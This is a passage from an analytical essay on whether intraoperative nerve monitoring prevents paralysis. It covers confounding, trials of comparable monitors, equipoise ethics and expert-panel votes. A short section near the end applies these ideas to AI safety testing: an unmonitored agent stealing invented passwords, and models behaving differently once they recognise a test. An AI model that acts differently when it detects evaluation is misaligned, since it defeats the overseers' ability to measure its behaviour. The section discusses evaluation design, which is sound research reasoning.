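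Pooling studies does not help much either. *Intraoperative Neuromonitoring for Anterior Cervical Spine Surgery* (Ajiboye and colleagues, 2017) combined ten studies with 26,357 patients and reported "no difference" for disc removal and fusion in the neck. The odds ratio was 0.73, with a confidence interval from 0.29 to 1.83, so the data are compatible with anything from a 71% reduction in the odds of injury to an 83% increase. Injuries followed only 0.20% of these operations, which left very few to compare. The finding does not extend to corpectomy, the removal of a whole vertebral body, where the risk was about five times as high. *Intraoperative Neurophysiological Monitoring in Contemporary Spinal Surgery* (Zanin, Broglio and colleagues, 2025) cites a larger analysis of 187,162 neck patients by El Choueiri and colleagues, which found an odds ratio of 0.90 that was not significant. In the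 subgroup whose teams combined SSEPs, MEPs and EMG, the ratio was 0.39. Teams that record all three may well differ from other teams in other ways, and a larger sample makes the estimate more precise without reducing that bias.

Careful researchers can limit how much hidden differences might explain. Ney and colleagues tested the suspicion that hospitals with monitoring do better surgery. They dropped every hospital that had reported no monitoring that year, which removed 38% of the unmonitored operations, and the association remained. Hidden differences also couldn't plausibly explain a very large effect, such as unmonitored patients waking paralysed ten times as often. But the overall estimates for routine surgery lie mostly between 0.6 and 0.9. A surgeon's private judgement that one spinal canal looks tighter than another could easily produce a difference of that size, so the second claim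 holds for routine surgery.

### Two monitors that came into use before the trials

Two other monitors are closer comparisons to nerve monitoring than medicine's more dramatic reversals, such as the heart-rhythm drugs that turned out to raise the death rate.

The first is cardiotocography, which continuously records a baby's heartbeat and the mother's contractions during labour. A worrying trace can prompt staff to deliver the baby quickly, by caesarean section if necessary. Doctors introduced continuous monitoring to prevent deaths and cerebral palsy. The alternative is to listen to the heartbeat at intervals with a hand-held device. *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)* (2017), a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, draws on 13 trials with more than 37,000 women.

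| Outcome | Risk with continuous monitoring relative to listening at intervals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Death of the baby around birth | 0.86 | 0.59 to 1.23 |
| Seizures in the newborn | 0.50 | 0.31 to 0.80 |
| Cerebral palsy | 1.75 | 0.84 to 3.63 |
| Caesarean section | 1.63 | 1.29 to 2.07 |

Continuous monitoring halved the rate of seizures but showed no clear effect on deaths. The figures for cerebral palsy, which come from two trials, are hard to reconcile with a substantial reduction. Dakkak, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) report in *Continuous External Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring During Labor* that for every 667 women monitored continuously, one baby avoids a seizure and 15 more women have a caesarean.

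Researchers could hardly have identified those 15 extra caesareans from hospital records. Staff watch difficult labours more closely, and difficult labours end in caesareans more often anyway, so close monitoring and caesareans would go together in the records even if monitoring caused none of the operations. Because researchers assigned monitoring at random, they could attribute the extra operations to the monitor and the way staff responded to it.

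Continuous monitoring is still standard care. In WHYY's *Investigating the high rates of C-sections*, the journalist Sarah Kliff reports that hospitals keep it out of fear of lawsuits and for business and efficiency reasons.

The second monitor is the pulse oximeter, which shines light through the skin to measure how much oxygen the blood carries. *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* (Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014) reviewed five randomised trials. One Danish trial supplied 20,802 of the 22,992 patients. Its organisers mostly randomised whole operating theatres to use an oximeter or not. Staff diagnosed low oxygen in 7.9% of the patients with an oximeter and 0.4% of those without one, and they gave the monitored patients more oxygen. Yet 10% of the monitored patients had a complication and 1.1% died in hospital, compared with 9.4% and 1.0% of the others.

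In a smaller trial in the review, every patient wore an oximeter, but staff could not see the control group's readings. Oxygen shortages in the recovery room were between 1.5 and 3 times less common when staff could see the readings. So the monitor detected the problem, and the staff corrected it. But the Danish trial did not find any effect of this on patients' recovery. Pedersen and colleagues suspect that raising a patient's oxygen from marginal to satisfactory makes little difference.

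Hiding the readings from staff would, in principle, also resolve the ambiguity in the nerve-monitoring data. The equipment would record signals in a control group, but nobody would see them during surgery. Researchers could then count how many control patients with a signal change developed a deficit. Comparing that figure with the one for patients whose surgeons acted on alerts would give the share of injuries that the surgeons' response reverses. Such a trial might not be ethical, however.

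Anaesthetists kept using oximeters after the Danish result, for both good and bad reasons. They already relied on them. In the trial, 80% of anaesthetists said they felt more secure with an oximeter, and 18% recalled one helping to avert a serious event. These recollections are weaker evidence than they seem, because the treatment paradox applies here too.

The limits of the trial give better reasons for keeping the oximeter. The trial was large enough to detect a fall in complications from 9.5% to 8%, but an oximeter might be worth using because it catches rare disasters, such as a breathing tube in the gullet instead of the windpipe. The trial recorded seven deaths possibly due to anaesthesia, three with an oximeter and four without, which are too few to support a conclusion. It also recorded signs of strain on the heart from poor blood supply in 12 monitored patients and 26 unmonitored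 ones, which may reflect a real benefit or chance, given the many comparisons made. The hospitals were well staffed, so an oximeter may have helped less there than it would elsewhere. The main consequences of using one were extra oxygen, more frequent use of a drug that reverses opioids, and a longer stay in the recovery room, all far less serious than an unnecessary caesarean. Keeping the oximeter was defensible, though the trial gave little positive support for it.

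These two cases show that a monitor can detect a real problem and prompt a sensible response without reducing the harm that people adopted it to prevent. They do not prove that nerve monitoring will also disappoint. If the signals vanish just after a surgeon seats a rod, the surgeon has something specific to undo, whereas an obstetrician who sees an abnormal heartbeat trace often has to guess at the cause. The fetal trials also compared one way of monitoring with another, while a surgeon without nerve monitoring has very little information about the spinal cord until the patient wakes.

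### What monitoring costs

If monitoring were free and harmless, hospitals could use it everywhere without knowing whether it helps. But Ney and colleagues found that monitored patients had hospital charges 39% higher than other patients, or 9% higher after adjustment. Cole and colleagues report payments 8% to 24% higher, although the dollar amounts in their abstract don't match those percentages.

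Correa and colleagues raise the possibility that monitoring alerts lead surgeons to leave part of a tumour behind. They also suggest that stable signals may encourage surgeons to remove more of it. These effects might cancel out, since the studies that measured how much tumour surgeons removed found no difference with monitoring. But when a surgeon avoids a deficit by leaving tumour behind, that tumour may grow back, and studies that stop recording outcomes at 30 days will miss the regrowth.

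Paralysis is so expensive and so terrible that monitoring could pay for itself even if it rarely helps, provided the operation is risky enough. Zanin and colleagues cite an economic model by Ney and colleagues that puts the cost of monitoring at $1,535 per operation and finds it worthwhile wherever the risk of a neurological complication exceeds 0.3%. The risk is well above that for surgery on a rigid, severely curved spine, but below it for disc removal and fusion in the neck, where Ajiboye and colleagues found a risk of 0.20%.

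However, the 0.3% threshold depends on the model's assumed prevention rate of 52.4%, and halving that rate would roughly double the threshold. Ney and colleagues note that monitored patients in their national records had fewer complications, which fits the model's predicted 49% reduction in risk, but confounding could produce that agreement as easily as a real benefit could. If monitoring caused the whole difference, hospitals would have to monitor 167 patients to prevent one complication, at a total cost of about $256,000. That is a low price for preventing paralysis but a high one for preventing numbness that fades in a month, and the billing codes do not distinguish the two. The reply is therefore strongest for operations that are already dangerous. For other operations, it depends on the assumed prevention rate, which a trial would measure.

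### Trials of nerve monitoring

Researchers have run randomised trials of nerve monitoring, most often in thyroid surgery. A recurrent laryngeal nerve, which moves a vocal cord, runs close behind the gland on each side. Damage to one nerve makes the voice hoarse, and damage to both can obstruct breathing. With monitoring, the surgeon stimulates the nerve and checks that the muscles of the voice box respond. Without it, the surgeon finds and protects the nerve by sight alone.

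The largest single test was a trial of 1,000 patients. The insurer BlueChoice's coverage policy, *Intraoperative Neurophysiologic Monitoring*, treats it as the strongest evidence in the field and reports a significant reduction in nerve injuries among high-risk patients, such as those having cancer surgery. One would expect this pattern if monitoring works.

The evidence is less clear when the trials are pooled. *Informed Consent for Intraoperative Neural Monitoring in Thyroid and Parathyroid Surgery* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) summarises a Cochrane review of five randomised trials. Temporary vocal cord paralysis occurred for 2.2% of monitored nerves and 3.6% of unmonitored nerves, and permanent paralysis for 0.7% and 0.9%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

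Reviews that include non-randomised studies are more favourable to monitoring. *Protective Effects of Intraoperative Nerve Monitoring (IONM) for Recurrent Laryngeal Nerve Injury* found that monitoring reduced the rate of permanent injury by 0.26 percentage points. In *Does the Use of Intraoperative Neuromonitoring during Thyroid and Parathyroid Surgery Reduce*, which covers 67,887 nerves, permanent injury affected 0.69% of nerves with monitoring and 1.00% without, a significant difference.

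These rates of permanent injury are almost the same as those in the five trials, but the trials included only 2,895 nerves. That amounts to roughly 10 permanent injuries with monitoring and 13 without, a gap that chance could easily produce. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap among 67,887 nerves, but confounding could, because surgeons chose whom to monitor in most of those operations. *Iatrogenic Nerve Injuries in Head and Neck Surgeries* cites a study by Gunn and colleagues of 11,370 thyroid operations, in which nerve injuries followed 5.6% of monitored and 6.5% of unmonitored operations. After adjustment, monitoring had no independent effect. The agreement between the trials and the larger reviews is mildly reassuring, but the trials were too small to show a clear disagreement.

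Wu and colleagues, who write for an international group that promotes thyroid nerve monitoring, think a large enough trial is unworkable. Permanent injuries are so rare that it would probably need more patients than even a group of hospitals could enrol. They acknowledge that it would therefore be "misleading and unethical" to tell patients that good evidence shows monitoring reduces nerve paralysis. They still favour monitoring, partly because a lost signal on the first side lets the surgeon stop before operating on the second. Paralysis of both vocal cords is the worst outcome and among the rarest, so five trials with about two dozen permanent injuries between them could not measure that benefit.

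Spine surgeons have also run a few small trials. Zanin and colleagues cite one by Yu and colleagues of 46 patients having surgery through the front of the neck. Twelve weeks later, 3 of the 23 monitored patients and 10 of the 23 unmonitored ones had trouble swallowing. In other randomised work, Calancie and colleagues found that surgeons placed fewer screws dangerously close to the spinal cord when they received the results of an electrical test while preparing each screw's path. These trials show that patients and surgeons will accept random assignment in spine surgery, at least when the outcome is something other than paralysis. Difficulty swallowing and screw position are both worth improving, but the specialists disagree about a different injury.

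### What random assignment leaves open

Random assignment makes a comparison fair, but a randomised trial can still be too small to detect a real effect. The thyroid trials were too small to detect a plausible reduction in permanent injury, and even the Danish oximetry trial, with more than 20,000 patients, was too small to detect a difference in deaths under anaesthesia. A null result from such a trial mainly rules out large effects on common outcomes. It does not prove that a monitor is useless, though some readers took "no difference" in neck surgery to mean that monitoring has no effect.

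The result of a fair comparison in one place may not hold in another. Most of the fetal monitoring trials took place before 1994, and one trial from 1985 with almost 13,000 women dominates the results. Those women had one-to-one care throughout labour, which many hospitals today do not provide. Dakkak and colleagues' figures also imply that only about 1 in 28 women in the comparison group had a caesarean, far fewer than in most rich countries now. The same monitor might therefore add a different number of operations in a modern ward.

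Hospitals that accept the same trial results may still be right to make different decisions. According to *Safe and sound oxygen therapy for extremely preterm infants*, hospitals adopted oxygen monitors for premature babies many years before trials tested how to use them. Those trials compared higher and lower targets for oxygen in the blood. Higher targets reduced deaths and a severe bowel disease but caused more eye damage. A high target therefore offers more benefit in a unit with many deaths and poses more risk in one where many babies develop severe eye disease. The trials did not require withholding the monitor from any baby, and a trial in spine surgery could likewise compare alert thresholds or responses while still monitoring every patient.

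Nerve monitoring depends on skill, which is harder to standardise than a target. Wu and colleagues expect a surgeon to place the electrodes correctly, check that the patient has had the right dose of muscle relaxant, and tell a true loss of signal from a fault in the equipment. In the records that Ney and colleagues used, the person in charge of monitoring might have been a neurologist with years of training or a surgeon with an automated device, and the data did not distinguish them. Ney and colleagues would like the next studies to compare these arrangements. A trial that mixed them might find no average benefit even if expert monitoring worked well.

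A trial of a monitor always tests staff behaviour too, because staff must know they have the monitor to respond to its alerts. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that future oximetry trials specify in advance how staff should respond to a reading. In spine surgery, the organisers would have to choose a blood pressure target, on which published checklists disagree, and decide how long a surgeon should wait for signals to return before ending the operation. If such a trial found no benefit, the reason might be those choices rather than the monitor.

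## Whether it is ethical to withhold monitoring for a trial

A randomised trial of whether nerve monitoring prevents paralysis would require some patients to have dangerous operations without it. Many specialists think that would be wrong. A long-standing rule of research ethics allows doctors to assign patients randomly to one of two treatments only while they do not know which is better. Ethicists call this uncertainty equipoise. Whether equipoise exists for nerve monitoring depends largely on whose uncertainty counts.

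### One surgeon's doubt and a profession's disagreement

The legal scholar Charles Fried tied equipoise to the individual doctor. As *Rehabilitating equipoise* (2003) summarises his account, a physician may offer a patient a place in a trial only if genuinely unsure which treatment to prefer. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, objected that hardly any trial could meet this standard. A hunch or the first encouraging result is enough to end one doctor's uncertainty. A surgeon who has seen a patient's signals vanish when a rod was inserted and return when it was removed is unlikely to feel undecided about monitoring.

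Freedman proposed clinical equipoise instead, meaning honest disagreement among expert clinicians about which treatment is better. Under this standard, a surgeon with a firm preference can take part if she recognises that competent colleagues prefer the alternative. Freedman thinks investigators could tell an ethics committee that they would want their favoured treatment for their own families and still run the trial, because a preference has no ethical authority until the evidence behind it would convince the profession. They should tell patients about the disagreement, and about their own preference if it is strong and rests on more than a hunch. Any patient can then decline to take part.

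Freedman also requires a design that can reasonably be expected to settle the dispute, which is hard to achieve for nerve monitoring. Surgeons disagree most openly about routine operations, where injuries are so rare that a trial of realistic size would convince nobody. A trial in patients with tumours inside the spinal cord could settle the question with far fewer people, but most specialists in that field have already made up their minds.

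### The case against a trial

Defenders of monitoring argue roughly as follows:

1. Alerts detect injuries while they are still reversible.
2. When the team responds, it often reverses them.
3. Some patients who have surgery without monitoring will therefore suffer paralysis that monitoring would have prevented.
4. Nobody may expose patients to avoidable paralysis for the sake of research, so a trial would be unethical.

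Surgeons at Loyola University found little support for step 1 in their own records. *The Significance of Motor Evoked Potential Changes* reports 244 operations with MEP monitoring, after which 31 patients had new weakness. Monitoring had produced an alert in only 4 of them, a sensitivity of 13%, compared with 90% in the pooled AO Spine data. Successful rescues cannot fully explain the gap, because even if all 15 patients who had an alert and no deficit were rescues, monitoring would have caught only 19 of 46 impending injuries, or 41%. But the surgeons counted any new weakness, including shoulder weakness from a single nerve root in the neck, whereas MEPs mainly test the spinal cord, so the series is a poor guide to how often monitoring misses a paralysing injury.

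The Loyola records are also relevant to step 2. Signals recovered to at least half of baseline in 16 of the 19 patients with alerts, yet 4 of those 16 woke with a deficit. None of the 3 patients whose signals stayed below that level had a deficit on waking. These numbers are too small for a firm conclusion, but they are a reason for caution in assuming that a recovered signal means an injury was prevented. The animal experiments that the American Academy of Neurology relied on, and episodes such as the 15-year-old girl's first alert, provide better support for step 2.

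Step 3 is probably true of the most dangerous operations but is much less certain for routine ones, where false alerts far outnumber true ones and an unnecessary response can also do harm.

Step 4 is the weak point. Every trial of a treatment that turns out to work has exposed its control group to avoidable harm. Such trials are acceptable because nobody could demonstrate the benefit beforehand. The Loyola surgeons apply this standard to monitoring and conclude that "equipoise really does exist". They are clearly right about routine surgery, and their hospital performed 60% of its spinal operations without a monitor.

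Whether a trial could ethically withhold monitoring is less clear for the highest-risk surgery. The AO Spine panel strongly recommends monitoring there, while the American neurosurgeons' guideline does not make it the standard of care. *Intramedullary spinal cord and filum tumours* describes monitoring as mandatory for tumours inside the cord, but reports good results from a hospital that had used it on only two patients. Those results show that an experienced team was willing to operate without monitoring, but without a comparison group they do not show that monitoring was unnecessary.

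If specialists agree for poor reasons, such as habit or fear of lawsuits, their agreement still ends clinical equipoise under Freedman's standard and rules out the trial that might have corrected them. Freedman counts a preference only if it rests on public evidence that convinces the profession, but he offers no way to tell whether the profession was right to be convinced.

One hospital has reported running the kind of trial that opponents rule out. *Application evaluation of intraoperative ultrasound combined with neuro electrophysiological detection* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes randomising 60 patients with spinal cord gliomas, half to ordinary surgery under a microscope and half to the same surgery with ultrasound and nerve monitoring added. A year later, the group given ultrasound and monitoring scored better on daily functioning. Within two years, 4 of the 30 patients in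 that group had a recurrence, compared with 11 of the 30 in the other.

This is weak evidence for monitoring. Ultrasound helps a surgeon find the edge of a tumour and could account for much of the difference, and Li and colleagues don't report how many patients were newly paralysed. They also report a significant difference in complete remission, 16 patients against 10, but recalculating from those counts gives a P value of about 0.12, not 0.04. They may not have run a randomised trial, because the patients entered hospital between 2016 and 2018, the ethics approval dates from May 2020, and the discussion lists "retrospective analysis" among the limitations.

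Recording the signals and hiding them from the surgeon would teach researchers more than leaving the monitor out, but it is harder to justify. Many competent surgeons operate without a monitor, but hardly any would want not to know about a signal loss that a machine in the room had already recorded. Freedman compares investigators who agree not to look at a trial's early results to a doctor who never phones the laboratory for a patient's test result, a comparison that fits hidden nerve signals better than it fits early trial results.

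### Parachutes

Doctors who think a trial of their treatment would be absurd often compare it to a parachute. The comparison comes from a satirical paper, *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge* (Smith and Pell, 2003), which reported a search that found no randomised trials of parachutes and suggested that the most radical champions of evidence-based medicine take part in one. The underlying point is sound, because a trial adds nothing if nearly everyone dies without a measure and nearly everyone lives with it.

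Fifteen years later, Yeh, Valsdottir and colleagues (2018) ran the trial, reported in *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft*. They asked 92 people on aircraft whether they would jump with either a parachute or an empty backpack, assigned at random. The 23 who took part, most of them investigators, jumped an average of 0.6 metres from parked aircraft. Nobody in either group died or suffered a major injury, so the parachutes had no measurable benefit. The people who did not take part had been flying at an average of about 9,100 metres.

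The parachute trial satirises how trials enrol patients. Doctors who believe in a treatment keep the patients who need it most out of the trial, so a null result doesn't show whether the treatment would help those patients. A surgeon might agree to randomise simple lumbar fusions but insist on a monitor when correcting a 90-degree curve. The parachute trial also fails Freedman's requirement that a trial be able to settle the dispute. Yeh and colleagues calculated that 14 jumpers would be enough, but they assumed a jump from 4,000 metres, and the actual jumps were from far lower.

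Defenders of a treatment can also use selective enrolment to excuse any disappointing trial result. Xu and Prasad (2022), in *The use and meaning of the parachute metaphor in biomedicine*, give the example of stents for narrowed kidney arteries. Some defenders say the trials failed because doctors did not enrol the patients who needed stents most. Xu and Prasad reply that no randomised trial has shown a benefit in any group of patients.

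Xu and Prasad also looked at papers published from 2016 to 2020 that cited either of the two joke papers, and found 21 that compared a specific medical practice to a parachute. Researchers had tested 14 of these practices in randomised trials. By their count, the trials supported 5, refuted 7 and gave mixed results for 2. Even the practices that trials supported helped much less than a parachute does. A clot-dissolving drug given to stroke patients, for instance, raised the share left with little or no disability from 45.2% to 52.4%. A similar count that Prasad worked on in 2018 found 35 practices that had been compared to parachutes. Trials had supported 6, rejected 5 and given mixed results for 5, while trials of another 6 were unfinished or halted.

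"Refuted" is too strong for some of these practices. The verdict on surgery for mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung, rests on a feasibility study, and the practices that nobody has tested may include real parachutes. Still, a doctor's conviction that a practice is a parachute is evidently a poor guide to whether it works. Nerve monitoring does not look much like a parachute, since in the economic model of a 50-year-old patient with a 5% risk of injury, 95 of every 100 such patients would avoid injury without it.

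### When an effect is too large to need a trial

Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, offer something more useful than an analogy. They compare how fast a patient improves with treatment and without it. One of their examples is a child with a bead stuck in one nostril. The mother closes the other nostril and blows into the child's mouth, and the bead comes out within ten seconds. If it had been stuck for two hours, that is 720 ten-second periods without movement. Counting those as half a success, to avoid dividing by zero, gives

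rate ratio = (1/1) / (0.5/720) = 1,440.

A single success might be a fluke that somebody thought worth reporting, so they also looked for a case series and found one in which the technique worked for 15 of 19 children.

As a rule of thumb, Glasziou and colleagues suggest doing without a trial when the probability that chance produced the difference is below 0.01 and the rate ratio is above 10. The threshold of 10 comes from simulations in which confounding had to be implausibly strong to produce ratios beyond 5 to 10. Ratios of about 2 misled doctors about both hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene.

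The effect of a rod on a nerve signal can pass this test. If a team checks MEPs every five minutes for two hours without a change, then loses them at the first check after seating a rod, the ratio is 1/(0.5/24), or 48. That timing would occur by chance about 1 time in 25, so the team would need a second episode to satisfy the other condition. An effect on paralysis is harder to show this way, because paralysis is a possible future event, like a stroke, and Glasziou and colleagues rank such events as the least predictable without treatment. Because of the treatment paradox, nobody can count the patients whom monitoring saved from paralysis either.

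The argument therefore has to rest on comparisons of outcomes between groups, and those already described are not enough to support it. Without monitoring, the odds of injury were about seven times as high in the patients with an ossified spinal ligament and about 2.6 times as high in the pooled studies of tumours outside the cord.

The main comparison for tumours inside the spinal cord is *Motor evoked potential monitoring improves outcome after surgery* (Sala and Bricolo, 2006). It compares 50 patients monitored from September 2000 onwards with 50 chosen from the 301 on whom the same team had operated earlier without monitoring. Sala and Bricolo matched the groups for condition before surgery, type and position of tumour, and how much of the tumour the surgeons had removed, without looking at the outcomes. They graded neurological function on the McCormick scale.

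| Average change in grade since before surgery | Monitored | Unmonitored | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At discharge | −0.26 | −0.50 | 0.12 |
| At least three months later | +0.28 | −0.16 | 0.0016 |

The later result easily meets the condition on chance. It is impossible to tell whether it meets the condition on size, because the published averages do not show how many patients got worse. The results would match those averages exactly if 24 of the 50 unmonitored patients dropped a grade and 16 gained one, while 2 of the monitored patients dropped a grade and 16 gained one. In that case, the unmonitored patients got worse 12 times as often. The results would also match if 12 unmonitored patients dropped a grade and 4 gained one, while 4 monitored patients dropped a grade and 18 gained one, but then the unmonitored patients got worse only 3 times as often.

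A ratio of 12 would be hard to dismiss, but a ratio of 3 could easily be due to the experience the team had gained by the time it began monitoring. The study also matched patients by how much tumour the surgeons removed. Sala and Bricolo treated a fall of more than 50% in the D-wave, a motor signal recorded directly from the spinal cord, as the main reason to stop operating. If monitoring sometimes made them stop too early, the matching would hide that harm. The study is a good reason to expect a benefit in these patients, but it does not make a trial unnecessary.

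### Designs that offer a compromise

Most proposals try to preserve monitoring for every patient who seems to need it. The least intrusive is a large observational study across many hospitals, which Howick and colleagues recommend in *Foundations for evidence-based intraoperative neurophysiological monitoring*. No patient would lose monitoring because of the study, but confounding by indication would remain.

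The Loyola surgeons expect a control group to cause practical problems, such as having to send the monitoring staff home on the morning of an operation. In *The Significance of Motor Evoked Potential Changes*, they instead suggest monitoring every patient and following a fixed protocol after each loss of signal. They hope to calculate how many patients a hospital must monitor to prevent one injury. Their design could not provide that number, because a signal can recover without an injury having been prevented.

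Another option is to randomise only when the surgeons themselves are in equipoise. Several surgeons review each patient's scans, and the patient enters the trial only if they are undecided or disagree about monitoring. No surgeon has to act against her own judgement, which should make recruitment easier, though on Freedman's view ethics does not require this much caution. However, most patients with severe curves will be excluded, so a null result would apply to the patients surgeons were least worried about, just as the parachute trial's null result applied to jumps from parked aircraft.

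Researchers can also learn from patients who refuse randomisation. In a trial of braces for adolescents with scoliosis, which reported in 2013, families who declined random assignment could choose a brace or observation, and the researchers followed them alongside the randomised patients. A similar preference arm in a monitoring trial would show how patients who insist on a monitor differ from those who accept randomisation. If monitoring had the same direction of effect in both parts of the trial, the randomised result would be easier to apply to other patients, but if the results differed in direction, only the randomised part would be free of confounding.

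Comparing two kinds of monitoring avoids the ethical problem of withholding it. The trial at Rush University Medical Center compares the hospital's usual monitoring with NeuroVision, a system the surgeon reads directly. Hospitals short of trained monitoring staff would like to know whether the simpler system is good enough. But the trial has no unmonitored group, so it cannot show that either system prevents injuries.

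It will be hard even to compare the two systems in the Rush trial, which enrols patients with degenerative disease and excludes anyone with cancer or a recent spinal injury. If 1% of its 148 patients were injured, that would be one or two people. The public record also describes the main outcome, new neurological injury, as a decrease in SSEPs and MEPs. On that definition, a system that gave more false alerts would appear to injure more patients. Rush University Medical Center began the trial in September 2020 and now expects to finish in December 2027.

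### The control patient in an AI trial

A developer could test whether a safety measure prevents harm by switching it off for randomly chosen users. For some measures, such as a filter that blocks dangerous medical advice, those users would be in the position of control patients. The developer could ask them for consent, but agreement to the terms of service would not count for much. Freedman wants patients to be told that experts disagree and to be free to refuse, and neither is possible for a user who never learns of the trial.

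In AI, it is also less clear whose disagreement would count as equipoise. Freedman could appeal to a licensed profession whose shared standards already determine what counts as malpractice. AI has no such profession, and many of the people who know most about a safety measure work for the company that sells the model.

With other measures, the people at risk are outside the trial. If a company turns off its filter on weapons instructions for a tenth of its users, and one of them uses an answer to hurt somebody, the victim is in effect a patient in the control group. Nobody could have asked for the victim's consent, because nobody knew in advance who the victim would be. The user's consent doesn't solve this, since the user may be the attacker. An ethics committee could still ask whether competent people disagree about the filter's value, but even if they do, it would need a further reason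 to expose the public, such as good evidence that the model is too weak to help an attacker.

When researchers test copies of a model in isolation, no patient has to go without monitoring. They can give an agent invented passwords and simulated colleagues, leave the monitor off, and let the agent misbehave. They would not need equipoise, because even a monitor that everyone believes in can be left out if nobody gets hurt. As long as the isolation holds, these tests avoid the main ethical obstacle that trials in surgery face.

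The isolation that protects people also makes the test less like real use. The parachute trial by Yeh and colleagues had a more severe form of this problem, because nobody fell far enough to get hurt and so the trial could not show whether parachutes prevent injury. An unmonitored copy of a model can still fail in a test environment, and researchers can count the passwords it steals. But they would miss failures that occur only with real users and systems, or that disappear when a model recognises a test.

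## How much weight expert consensus can bear

Surgeons have to decide whether to monitor their next patient even though nobody has run the trial, and many look to expert panels for advice. A panel can reach three kinds of consensus. Its members may agree on what existing studies found, for example that MEPs detect about 90% of injuries. They may agree on an estimate of something nobody has measured, such as the share of detected injuries that surgeons reverse in time. Or they may agree on a recommendation, such as monitoring every patient with a tumour inside the spinal cord.

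A summary of studies can bear a lot of weight, because anyone who doubts it can read the studies. An estimate deserves about as much trust as the experts' record on similar questions, and usually nobody has kept that record. An agreement to act can be sensible even when the evidence is poor, but it is not evidence that monitoring prevents paralysis, although patients who read the words "strong recommendation" could understandably think so.

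### What the AO Spine panel voted on

The AO Spine guideline mixes all three, but Fehlings and colleagues published enough of the voting to separate them. These are the main votes behind the recommendation to monitor high-risk patients. The threshold for the recommendation was 80%.

| Question | Vote | What the panel had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Are the benefits large? | 100% yes | Accuracy studies and a few non-randomised comparisons |
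| Are the harms small? | 100% yes | Experience; nobody has measured the harm from false alerts |
| How certain is the evidence? | 83% moderate, 8.5% low, 8.5% high | A review with a formal rating of low |
| Do the benefits outweigh the harms? | 82% "probably" | The answers above |
| How large are the costs? | 90% moderate, 10% negligible | No studies, by the panel's own account |
| Is monitoring cost-effective? | 82% probably, 9% yes, 9% probably not | A model that assumes monitoring prevents every injury |
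| Do the benefits *clearly* outweigh the harms in most settings? | 82% yes | The answers above |
| Should surgeons offer monitoring? | 91% yes | The answers above |

The panel was unanimous about the size of the benefits and harms, the questions on which it had the least evidence to summarise. Fehlings and colleagues justify the vote on benefits partly by stating that monitoring has been shown to reduce the risk of injury. However, the panel's own review measured accuracy, and the guideline's main comparison of outcomes is the study by Kim and colleagues, whose unmonitored patients came from an earlier period. Fehlings and colleagues also describe the evidence of benefit as limited to Class III and Class IV, the two lowest classes. The unanimous vote is therefore mostly the panel's estimate. It may well be correct, but it adds little to what the few weak comparisons show.

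The vote on certainty is odder, because ten in twelve voters called the evidence moderate when the formal rating was low for every monitoring method. Their reason was that most of the individual studies had a low risk of bias, which is true of 61% of the MEP studies and 56% of the SSEP studies. But the formal rating was low because of inconsistency, small numbers of injured patients and signs of unpublished results, which can make the combined evidence unreliable even when most of the studies are sound. Fehlings and colleagues published the low rating, to their credit, but the people who voted for a strong recommendation mostly believed they had moderate evidence, which would ordinarily permit one.

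The panel also moved from "probably" to "clearly" without reporting anything new. This matters because GRADE reserves strong recommendations for cases where the balance is clear. The percentages fit a vote of 10 to 12 people. If 11 voted on the final balance, 82% is nine of them, and one more dissenter would have lowered the figure to 73%, leaving no consensus.

A panel this small is also a poor guide to a profession's opinion. If 70% of all specialists held some view, about three in ten randomly chosen panels of 11 would still reach the 80% threshold. Real panels are not chosen at random, since organisers tend to invite people who have published on the subject.

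The same guideline also recommends that hospitals identify high-risk patients in advance, discuss them as a team and follow a protocol during surgery. Support for this recommendation was stronger, with 93% agreeing that the benefits clearly outweigh the harms. The panel still made it only a weak recommendation, because the certainty of the evidence was very low and nobody had tested whether such preparation reduces injuries. Here the panel did not treat its own agreement as a substitute for studies.

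### When weak evidence can support a strong recommendation

Fehlings and colleagues defend the strong recommendation by pointing out that the quality of evidence is only one factor in GRADE. Others include patients' values, costs, feasibility and fairness, which can offset weak evidence if they all favour monitoring.

That account of the system is accurate but generous. In a later statement of GRADE's core rules, Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) class costs, feasibility, acceptability and fairness as secondary, and expect low-certainty evidence to lead to a conditional recommendation except in special circumstances. In any case, the panel's votes on the secondary factors did not all favour monitoring. 82% voted that feasibility varies, because many hospitals lack the staff and equipment. The whole panel agreed that wider use would reduce inequality between rich and poor countries, but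 a recommendation that poor hospitals cannot afford to follow might just as easily increase it.

*When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, MAGICapp's help page for guideline writers, lists the five special circumstances that GRADE's developers have spelled out. Three justify a strong recommendation against something, such as a drug with an uncertain benefit and a well-established harm. The fourth applies when two options seem to work equally well and one is clearly safer or cheaper. The fifth is a life-threatening situation in which a treatment might help. For example, the World Health Organization strongly recommended the antiviral drug oseltamivir for avian influenza. The only evidence came from seasonal influenza, but avian influenza killed many of those infected and there was no effective alternative.

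Monitoring in high-risk surgery resembles this example fairly closely. Paralysis is seldom fatal, but in *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, Chong, Sharp and colleagues (2023) include catastrophic situations in the category too. The category also requires that the harms are not prohibitive, that patients highly value even an uncertain benefit, and that the extra cost is small relative to the benefit. The first two conditions are easy to accept for someone facing a real chance of paralysis. On cost, Fehlings and colleagues cite a lifetime figure of $5.1 million for a 25-year-old paralysed from high in the neck. At the $1,535 per operation in the economic model by Ney and colleagues, monitoring would pay for itself by preventing one such injury in about 3,300 operations. Most spinal cord injuries cost less than that, but the margin is large.

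MAGICapp sums up the five situations as ones in which a panel would feel little regret if later evidence proved it wrong. If monitoring turned out to be useless in high-risk surgery, the wasted money and the harm from false alerts would be real but small compared with paralysis. However, this test doesn't account for how a strong recommendation affects later evidence. The recommendation can end clinical equipoise, and with it the chance of a trial, so the panel might never find out that it was wrong.

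The conditions seem to be met for tumours inside the cord and for rigid, severe curves. They are less clearly met for patients with myelopathy, in which a compressed spinal cord is already causing symptoms. The panel also put these patients on its high-risk list but conceded that this category is broad and open to interpretation. Fehlings and colleagues did not invoke any of the five situations, so readers have to construct this justification themselves.

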